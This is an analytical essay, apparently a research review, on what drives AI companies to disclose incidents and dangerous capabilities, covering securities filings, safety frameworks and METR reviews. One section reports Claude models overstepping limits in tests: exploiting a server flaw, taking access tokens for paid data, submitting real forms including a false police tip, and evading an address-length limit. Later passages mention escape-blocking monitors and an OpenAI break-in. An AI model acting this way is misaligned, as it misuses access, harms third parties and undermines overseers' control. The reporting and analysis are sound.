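Only 6% of the 972 occasions came within a year of an incident of the same type at the same company. This looks like strong evidence against harm as a driver, but at any given time few companies have had a recent incident of a particular type. A rough calculation from the study's totals shows how few:

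1. At least 240 companies had filings in force at any time. Multiplied by 24 risk types, that makes at least 5,760 combinations of company and risk.
2. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and they have only 120 combinations between them.
3. The other companies had roughly 270 incidents from 2023 onwards, or about 70 a year.
4. At most about 190 of the 5,760 combinations, or 3%, therefore had an incident in the previous year.

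By this estimate, companies were about twice as likely to start disclosing a risk after an incident of their own. Large companies have more incidents and also write more about AI, which may explain the difference. The 6% figure shows that companies usually began to disclose a risk for some other reason, but it does not rule out an effect of harm.

Warnings about cyberattacks went through a similar change. Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013) found that the security risks companies disclosed were related to the breaches they later suffered. Li, No and Wang (2018) found that this link weakened after the SEC's 2011 guidance, because companies then disclosed the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it.

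A hypothetical example shows how much information such a change can destroy. Suppose ten of 100 companies have weak security, and eight of those ten warn investors, as do ten of the other 90. A company that warns then has a 44% chance of having weak security. Once all 100 companies warn, that chance falls to 10%, and the warning no longer helps investors tell which companies are weak.

AI warnings seem to have become less informative in the same way, even though the SEC has not adopted disclosure rules specific to AI. Between 2016 and 2019, Tesla was involved in every system failure whose risk type a company disclosed, and it had reason to expect crashes. An AI warning from that period therefore revealed something about the company, but by 2026 most companies in the study had one.

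### Does disclosure follow the company's costs?

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings when it could cost them money. A car crash can lead to recalls and lawsuits, and someone an algorithm discriminates against can complain or sue. But when disinformation harms the public as a whole, hardly anyone has a claim against the company. This would explain why the researchers found that disclosure was highest for system failures, lower for discrimination and privacy, and lowest for social harms.

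In their filings, companies named only themselves as victims in 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in one category, which consists mostly of malfunctions. The harms they cited were fines, lost revenue or a damaged reputation.

Other results fit less well. Companies disclosed the risk type in 58% of fraud cases, even though fraud should cost them little because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The results for Amazon and Apple fit even less well. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only eight of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72, although some of these incidents injured workers or disappointed customers. The researchers suggest that a single incident is too small to matter to such a large company, especially one whose main business is not AI. But Alphabet is also very large, and it had disclosed the relevant risk before 44%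 of its incidents.

Companies were also more likely to have disclosed the risk beforehand when they had only supplied the AI involved (58% of incidents) than when they had only used it (24%). The researchers point out that the legal test concerns financial risk, not role. Suppliers may know more about how their systems can fail, which would support the idea that companies disclose the dangers they have evidence of.

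Cost also does not easily explain how fast some warnings spread. Before 2024, companies missed 85% of incidents in which AI demeaned or stereotyped social groups, but since then they have missed 3%. The general rush to add AI warnings is a simpler explanation, since the legal cost of such incidents may have risen, but probably not so suddenly.

More fundamentally, the study does not measure costs. A company might leave out its effect on the news media because the harm costs it nothing, or because admitting the harm would be expensive, for instance by helping a competition authority build a case. Both explanations predict silence, but the larger fines that Allmendinger and colleagues recommend should increase disclosure under the first and could reduce it under the second.

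Researchers could begin to distinguish the two by matching incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices. Tianqi Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that share prices react less to an incident when the company has already disclosed the risk, which suggests that investors learn something from the warnings.

These results may not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which the study excludes because they had no listed shares during the period. Unlisted developers write mainly for customers, governments and researchers, so their reasons for disclosure may differ.

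### Oil spills and toxic emissions

Research on pollution supports the idea that companies disclose more when they have more to lose, even if another company caused the accident. Patten found that other oil companies increased their environmental reporting after the Exxon Valdez spill. The increase was larger at bigger companies and at those that owned part of Alyeska, the consortium that ran the Alaskan pipeline and was supposed to lead the first response to a spill. These companies had not spilled the oil, but they had more to fear from public anger and new rules.

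The spill was also one of the most heavily reported accidents of its time, so the study cannot separate the effect of the harm from the effect of press attention. A less publicized measure of harm is the amount of toxic chemicals a company releases, which American factories have to report to the government every year. Using this measure, Patten found in 2002 that worse polluters disclose more, while Clarkson and colleagues found in 2008 that they disclose less.

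The two studies measured different things. Patten looked at annual reports for 1990 from companies in many industries. Clarkson and colleagues looked at environmental reports and websites from five heavily polluting industries in 2003. They gave most points for facts an outsider could check, such as emissions figures. A heavily polluting company has good reason to write at length about its commitment to the environment and little reason to publish detailed emissions data, so it could score high on Patten's measure and low on Clarkson's. Clarkson and colleagues also found some signs that companies with damaged reputations relied on claims that are hard to verify.

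A study that counted the documents AI developers published after an incident might find that harm increases disclosure, while one that counted the checkable facts in those documents could find that harm reduces it.

### What companies do after an incident

Securities filings can miss a company's reaction to an incident, because the company might apologise on its website or fix the product without telling investors. Two studies searched incident databases for reactions of any kind, and their results differ by a factor of ten.

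Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors began tagging official responses in 2023. Only 48 incidents, or 5%, had a tagged response, and almost none of the tagged reports were official statements. Some quoted a spokesperson who blamed a user or a supplier. Others described how victims, schools or legislators reacted.

Incidents where nobody knew who had built or used the AI were the most likely to be tagged with a response, making up 9% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. Most involved deepfakes, such as the fake nude images of pupils that circulated at a New Jersey high school, which drew responses from parents, police and members of Congress. Incidents where the same organisation had built and used the AI make up 45% of the database but 33% of those with responses. The tags therefore reflect public controversy more than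 the conduct of the companies responsible.

The study also suggests that a company's response depends on who was harmed. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to users in 2016. Seven years later, when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened a formal investigation within a month. This comparison rests on only two cases, and the researchers call the evidence tentative. They found firmer responses where a regulator or an existing law already applied, but no response from developers whose large language models caused harm in another company's product. This matters for frontier developers because many businesses build on their models.

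In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used a different database and a broader definition. They had a language model read the summaries and news articles for 1,060 incidents and record what anyone had done afterwards.

| Action after the incident | Share of 1,060 incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Legal action | 17% |
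| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| Penalty, such as a fine | 11% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 11% |
| Change to a law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

Companies were more than four times as likely to make a statement as to change the design of their AI. The statements include denials and excuses as well as apologies, which explains much of the difference from the 5% in the other study. Tesla's disclosure of vehicle logs after a crash, for instance, was fairly specific, but its purpose was to suggest that the driver was at fault.

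The 11% figure for design changes is rough. The language model disagreed with human coders on 13% of the actions they checked, so its error rate was about as large as the share it was measuring. Companies also make changes without announcing them, which would make the true figure higher. But these incidents had all attracted some public notice, and companies may fix unnoticed harms less often.

Expensive changes usually had an outside cause. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after one was in a serious accident in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute both changes to pressure from courts, regulators or the press. Regulators also imposed most of the penalties that Xiao and colleagues recorded.

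Companies may have no channel for hearing about harm. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that 36% of 264 AI companies had no policy for outsiders who want to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in such a policy. Companies that mentioned these risks mostly added the rules after incidents and academic research had exposed the problem. Model developers did so more often than companies that build on their models.

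### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) differs from most of these cases because it describes incidents that had done little harm and that outsiders had mostly not noticed. The report divides the incidents into four groups.

- **Running commands on a server.** During a test, Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation.
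- **Submitting real forms.** An unreleased model sent off a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step, but submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page.
- **Reaching paid data.** Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens, which work like passwords, from a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. While helping an Anthropic researcher, it used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to get data that the agency charges for.
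- **Getting around a limit on web addresses.** Several models used link-shortening services to evade a limit that Anthropic had set on the length of addresses, partly to block attacks.

Anthropic described most of this as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Search Engine Journal details the individual cases.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic interpreted this as Claude producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone. The tip went to spam and never reached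 investigators.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports the dates that the police published. Claude submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72, so the main failure was in monitoring. Once the company knew, it took nine days to tell the police and 11 to tell the public.

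Anthropic began searching its records in July, after a disclosure by its rival OpenAI. Harm cannot explain the search, because nobody had complained about the tip and the police had not noticed it. In August, while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found some that its search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and reported on 9 September that it had found no others as serious. OpenAI's disclosure and METR's request thus both helped to uncover harm that Anthropic's routine monitoring had missed.

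Several things could explain why Anthropic then published its report. The company said it believes in being open about what its models do. It had also told the agencies involved and the White House, any of which could have made the story public. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Philadelphia police announced the false tip on the morning of 9 October, the day Anthropic's report appeared. The company was also about to sell shares, which made it risky to conceal a known incident. A legal duty to report is a less likely reason, because California's rules mainly concern incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

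Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's account. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and gave fewer details than usual, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia case can be partly checked against the police statement, but the other organisations remain anonymous. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, while the White House's new unit for overseeing AI described the same events as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

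After these discoveries, Anthropic ended the automated test that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to the police. Besides cutting off live internet access in its evaluations, it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system the company had already built after the July break-ins, which blocks a model when it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. That system might not have stopped the false tip, because the test was meant to use real websites. The internet cutoff would have stopped the tip, but it applies only to evaluations, so it would not have stopped Claude from taking the state agency's paid data during ordinary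 work for a staff member.

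## Test results that show dangerous capabilities

Anthropic did not know about the false police tip until 72 days after Claude sent it. Safety frameworks are meant to let developers act before anyone gets hurt, based on tests of what a model could do. If frameworks worked as written, companies would use measured risk to decide when to add safeguards and what to publish, even if no reporter, court or campaigner took an interest.

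### The threshold mechanism

A typical framework connects evidence to action in four steps:

1. The developer sets a threshold, which describes a capability that would make severe harm much more likely.
2. It tests each new model to find out whether the model has that capability.
3. If the model has it, the developer adds the safeguards that the framework requires.
4. The developer publishes the results and explains its decision.

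OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production process without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and even during development for a Critical one.

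*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 describe safeguards against misuse, but only nine set capability thresholds. Under the other three, no test result automatically triggers stronger safeguards. Only seven companies commit to testing for a model's full capabilities. A model may fail at a task that it could do with better instructions or software tools, so careless testing can miss that a model has crossed the developer's threshold.

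Even careful tests rarely give a clear yes or no. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company asks 18 people to plan the production of a pathogen, nine with a model's help and nine without. The group with the model averages 60 points out of 100 and the other group 25, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 in each group. The gap is 35 points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 55. If the company's threshold is a gap of 50, the trial neither shows that the model has crossed it nor rules it out. The company could then release the model without extra safeguards under a framework that requires them only if danger is proven, but not under one that requires them unless safety is proven.

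### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy in 2025 came closer to requiring proof of safety. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse and theft.

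The relevant threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group could use only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). People with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those without it.

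Other results were less alarming. The Stack reported that expert testers noted "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process, but the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers. On short computational biology tasks, it did about as well as its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic concluded in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and added the safeguards as a precaution while it continued testing.

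Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day. Its test results were not close to the threshold, and Anthropic kept it under the older safeguards. Both models had the same developer and competitors and received similar press coverage, so the difference in test results best explains why Anthropic treated them differently. Few other cases make it this easy to separate the effect of measured risk from that of public attention.

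To prevent misuse, the new safeguards included separate AI models called classifiers, which checked users' requests and Claude's answers and blocked a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. To prevent theft, it used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are so large, this limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. At 10 megabytes a second, copying a terabyte would take almost 28 hours.

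After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Anthropic decided to strengthen protection for its next leading model, before it had final results for Opus 4. It was responding to a trend in its tests and wanted practice with the safeguards before it needed them. Press coverage cannot explain a decision made this early. TIME reported the ASL-3 decision only on the day of the release, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic's earlier promises may have mattered, though, since critics would have noticed if it had ignored its published policy.

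The published report described the safeguards in detail but did not name the weapons scenarios that worried Anthropic most, because the company feared that doing so would encourage misuse. The report also could not show that the safeguards would cover every use of the model, and Anthropic later admitted a gap in coverage on its contractors' platforms.

### OpenAI's first "High" classifications

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In February 2025, it had reported that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. This was the first product OpenAI treated as High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model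 could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI first classified a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It again said it lacked definitive evidence, this time that the model could automate attacks from start to finish, and again applied the safeguards anyway.

By September 2026 OpenAI was more certain. It announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would release the model broadly but at first let only trusted testers use its strongest hacking capabilities.

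| Model | Danger | What the company concluded | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Biological and other weapons | Could not rule out the threshold | Public, with new filters |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence, treated as High | Public, with new safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Hacking | No definitive evidence, treated as High | Public, with new safeguards |
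| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Hacking | Large jump in capability | Selected organisations only |
| Astra (September 2026) | Hacking | Reached Critical | Public, with the strongest hacking capabilities restricted |

Two competing developers tightened their safeguards as their tests showed more dangerous capabilities, and in the first three cases neither waited for proof. This fits the measured-risk hypothesis well. It fits less well with the idea that companies act only under pressure, because no known attack or lawsuit had forced either company to act. But OpenAI's biology decision was easier to make after Anthropic's, since Anthropic had already shown that a company could release a model with such filters and keep its customers.

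### What the Mythos tests showed

Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest example of measured risk influencing a developer, because Anthropic held back the whole model. In one experiment, Anthropic asked its models to write working attacks using flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla has since fixed. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

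Mythos Preview also improved in biology, but by less. According to *Section 2* of hugobowne's notes on its system card, participants in a virology trial averaged 0.27 out of 1 without a model and up to 0.68 with Mythos Preview. The plans of those using Mythos Preview still contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. The model could design DNA sequences that would assemble properly or ones that would evade DNA suppliers' checks, but could not reliably design sequences that did both.

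Anthropic restricted the model's release because of its hacking ability. thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that a public release would have given anyone with a credit card unknown ways to break into every major operating system and browser. Fixes take time to write and install, so Anthropic first gave the model to organisations that could repair widely used software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

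Anthropic wrote in the system card that its safety framework did not require the restriction. The company therefore made its most costly response to a test result outside the framework it had built for such responses. The decision supports measured risk as a driver but weakens the case for thresholds as one, since a study that counted only threshold crossings would have missed it.

Anthropic published the system card, the *Alignment Risk Update* and detailed benchmark results for a model that the public could not use. It also reported that staff using the model felt four times as productive on average. It had to publish some of this to explain why customers could not have the model.

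That June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The Firefox experiment measured exploitation, so the weaker evidence applies to the more famous claim that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws. A seven-month lead is still long enough to make a head start for defenders worthwhile.

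### Whether the warning was an advertisement

A warning alone is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and the model turned out to be harmless. Sceptics can cite this case to argue that such warnings are marketing.

Mythos Preview came with better evidence. The companies that received it could check whether it found real flaws, and thezvi reasoned that a false claim would have backfired quickly. Anthropic also lost sales by delaying general release. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei wrote that the company had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He thought the delay had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead.

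Amodei made a similar point about biology. He wrote that Anthropic's filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. The filters seem unlikely to be a marketing tactic, since they drive away biologists.

He has an interest in describing these decisions as sacrifices, and outsiders cannot see what sales Anthropic lost. thezvi accepts that the decisions were costly but suspects that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. For instance, a shortage of computing power would also be a reason to keep a release small. The large companies that got early access to Mythos Preview may also have become better customers.

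Marketing could explain why Anthropic announced the danger so prominently, but it doesn't explain the delay very well. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued the same warning and sold the model in April with light filters.

### Who chooses the tests

Developers choose which tests to run, and one that skips a test cannot get an alarming result from it. The company that tests most may therefore look the most dangerous. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for trials like the one on Claude Opus 4 at seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

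Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that Anthropic itself has warned that minor choices in a test's design can also change its results, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, ask whether the biology tests behind decisions like ASL-3 capture what an amateur would need. Writing a good plan is easier to test than growing a pathogen in a laboratory, and the two may require quite different skills.

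Developers can change the thresholds too. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report announced new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and assessed its models for those dangers. A new threshold may be better than the old one, but changing it makes successive reports harder to compare. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes the whole policy since February 2026 as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so readers mainly have to trust the company. The current policy relies less on fixed triggers and more on a written argument that the risk is acceptable.

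Outside evaluators can correct some of this, but developers usually set the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information. Readers of the public documents rarely learn whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

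METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026. In its May review, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude models automating research.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August report's claim that the risk from misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

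A low risk rating could come from a company with good safeguards or from one that has not yet built a dangerous model, so the reason for the rating matters as much as the rating itself. Models that are safe because they are well aligned may stay safe as they improve, but if they are safe because they lack some ability, the rating becomes less reassuring with each more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is close to a direct observation of selective disclosure, although Anthropic may have omitted the examples for security reasons. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but it let the unflattering judgement appear without doing either, and no conclusion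 changed during its checks.

By November METR had much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Evaluators can therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

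METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, shows that deeper access came with limits on what METR could publish. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR could disclose the redactions and say how much they mattered, but the public still has to take most of the argument on trust.

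### Whether more capable models get better system cards

If dangerous test results led developers to disclose more, more capable models should get fuller system cards and get them sooner. This could be tested with data on each model's capability, its release date, and the date and contents of its card, but no such dataset appears to have been published.

Mythos Preview had a detailed card before the public could use it, but xAI released Grok 4 without one, and Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. All three were among their makers' most capable models at the time, so whether and when a card came out seems to have depended more on the company than on the model's capability.

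The scores for the White House pledges offer slightly more support, because only Frontier Model Forum members published adequate safety evaluations. But the members' size could explain this just as well as their models' capability could.

A better study would compare models from the same company, counting the days between each model's release and its card, and the number of dangerous-capability tests in each card. Newer models are usually more capable and also appear under stricter laws, so the study would have to separate these two effects. Otherwise, a card that was longer because of a new law would look like a response to more dangerous capabilities.

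### Models that only the company uses

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, but the model can be dangerous before then. Developers use their best models to write code, generate training data and run experiments, often giving them access to systems that customers can't reach. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026, but the public did not learn of Mythos until the leak in late March. The most capable Anthropic model in the August risk report was "Model 2", which only the company's staff used. Anthropic judged it slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders did not know Model 2 existed before the report appeared, so they could not have asked for its test results.

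Charnock and colleagues write that outsiders would need to know how long such models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to fool the systems that monitor the models. California requires developers to send officials quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice calls for a description of how a model has been used. Neither the California requirement nor the EU code specifies what companies should tell the public.

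Even a company willing to disclose its models' misbehaviour may fail to do so because it does not know about it. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its monitoring does not cover every internal use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

Outside organizations have begun to assess AI systems inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant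 systems. They had so much material that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

That investigation followed an incident, and OpenAI agreed to it. Amodei has promised evaluators an ongoing presence at Anthropic, which could let them find a danger that the company has not thought to test for.

### When danger reduces disclosure

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes how its researchers used Mythos Preview to make two advances in breaking cryptography. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither advance affected any system in use.

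A little over four months later, Anthropic published far less about a more serious finding. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the government's newer standards, which should withstand quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods.

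The comparison is unusually close because the same company reported on the same field in the same year. Anthropic fully explained the findings that threatened nothing in use, but withheld the details of those that threatened working systems. The costly-disclosure model predicts this pattern if more dangerous results are more harmful to publish. Replacing cryptography is also slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their own systems to the new standards, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

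But the two companies did act on the danger. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop the models from helping with new attacks. A study that counted safety measures would find that measured risk had increased them, while one that counted published details would find that it had reduced them. Neither count would include the companies' private reports to the US government.

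The government's involvement makes it harder to identify why the companies went public. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. Their joint statement came three days after the National Security Agency revealed, on 2 December, that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting some current cryptography, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies probably kept the methods secret because of the danger, but they may have spoken publicly that week because of the agency's announcement and the press coverage.

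The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't work out how long they waited.

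## Legislation, governments and rival developers

In the cryptography case, US officials helped two developers decide what to publish and when. Governments can also influence companies without asking for anything, because a company may make promises to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. But a promise that delays a model hurts a company more when its competitors have not made the same promise.

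### Promising enough to avoid a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain voluntary restraint as a way to forestall regulation. People who want a law have to organise, raise money and lobby for it. Companies can therefore restrain themselves just enough that a stricter law would no longer be worth that effort.

In a simplified model, L is the level of safety that a law would impose, and v is the level that companies adopt voluntarily. Campaigning costs F and succeeds with probability p.

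1. If campaigners win, they gain L − v, the difference between the law and what companies already do.
2. They campaign only if p(L − v) is greater than F.
3. The lowest voluntary level that keeps them from campaigning is therefore v = L − F/p.

Suppose L is 10, p is 0.8 and F is 6. Companies then need to offer only 2.5. If a scandal brings campaigners members and money, so that F falls to 2, companies have to offer 7.5. If an unsympathetic government then takes office and p drops to 0.2, they no longer need to offer anything. Companies' promises should therefore rise and fall with the threat of a law.

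Companies will not always make the offer. If each unit of safety costs them 1, offering 7.5 units costs slightly less than the expected cost of 8 from an 80% chance of a law that costs 10. At p = 0.5 and F = 2, they would have to offer 6 units to avoid an expected cost of 5, so they would do better to risk the law.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, treating growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was more likely. They found that a greater threat of regulation led companies to cut their releases. But conservation groups also organise boycotts and attract reporters, so their membership does not measure the threat of regulation alone.

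The theory needs adjusting for AI because a developer can quickly rewrite a promise, while a factory rarely removes pollution equipment it has paid for. Campaigners who expect such changes have less reason to stop pushing for a law. The theory also treats an industry as a single actor, although each company would prefer its competitors to make the sacrifices.

### Tests in other industries

Threats of regulation seem to increase disclosure. Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to public and private politics*, studied whether companies disclosed their emissions and climate strategies to the Carbon Disclosure Project. According to the magazine SSIR, companies such as Dow Chemical and Exxon Mobil received environmental resolutions from shareholders between 2004 and 2006 and provided data in 2006 and 2007.

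Reid and Toffel found that companies were more likely to disclose their emissions if shareholders had filed a resolution against them or others in their industry. A state's threat to regulate their industry, or even a different one, also made disclosure more likely. A bill in one state could similarly make AI developers it would not cover more likely to publish safety measures. But Reid and Toffel measured disclosure, and a company can report its emissions without reducing them.

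Studies of what companies did after joining voluntary programmes are less encouraging. The American chemical industry introduced Responsible Care after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members, using data on about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The programme had no serious penalties for members that ignored its principles.

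A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that members' plants released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. Joining may have protected companies from criticism and so reduced the pressure on them to improve.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 133 American electric utilities and Climate Challenge, a programme in which utilities agreed with the Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. On average, participants cut their emissions no more than other utilities did. But early joiners made real reductions, while late joiners mostly did not. The early joiners had faced more political pressure in their states and depended more on regulators.

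Similarly, the first companies to sign the White House pledge later scored higher than those that joined in September 2023. Legislators and reporters paid the most attention to the first group, but that group also included the largest developers, which could explain the gap equally well.

### Safety frameworks and government deadlines

If governments influence when developers publish, safety frameworks should appear close to official deadlines. Many did.

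| Date | Document | Nearby government event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first framework | Six weeks before the UK's AI safety summit |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | Within seven weeks of that summit |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework | Four days before the Seoul pledge |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta's first framework | One week before the Seoul deadline, a summit in France |
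| 10 February 2025 | xAI's draft framework | The day that summit opened |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI's final framework | 18 days after EU duties for general-purpose models began |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's compliance framework | Just before California's SB 53 took effect |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI's governance framework | Nine weeks before the EU could fine developers |

The best evidence that the Seoul deadline led companies to publish is that Meta's and xAI's frameworks both appeared in February 2025, when it fell due. Neither company's models suddenly became more dangerous that week, and no incident or scandal involving either company explains the timing. But the promise was unenforced and its effect was limited, since six signatories still had no framework after the deadline passed.

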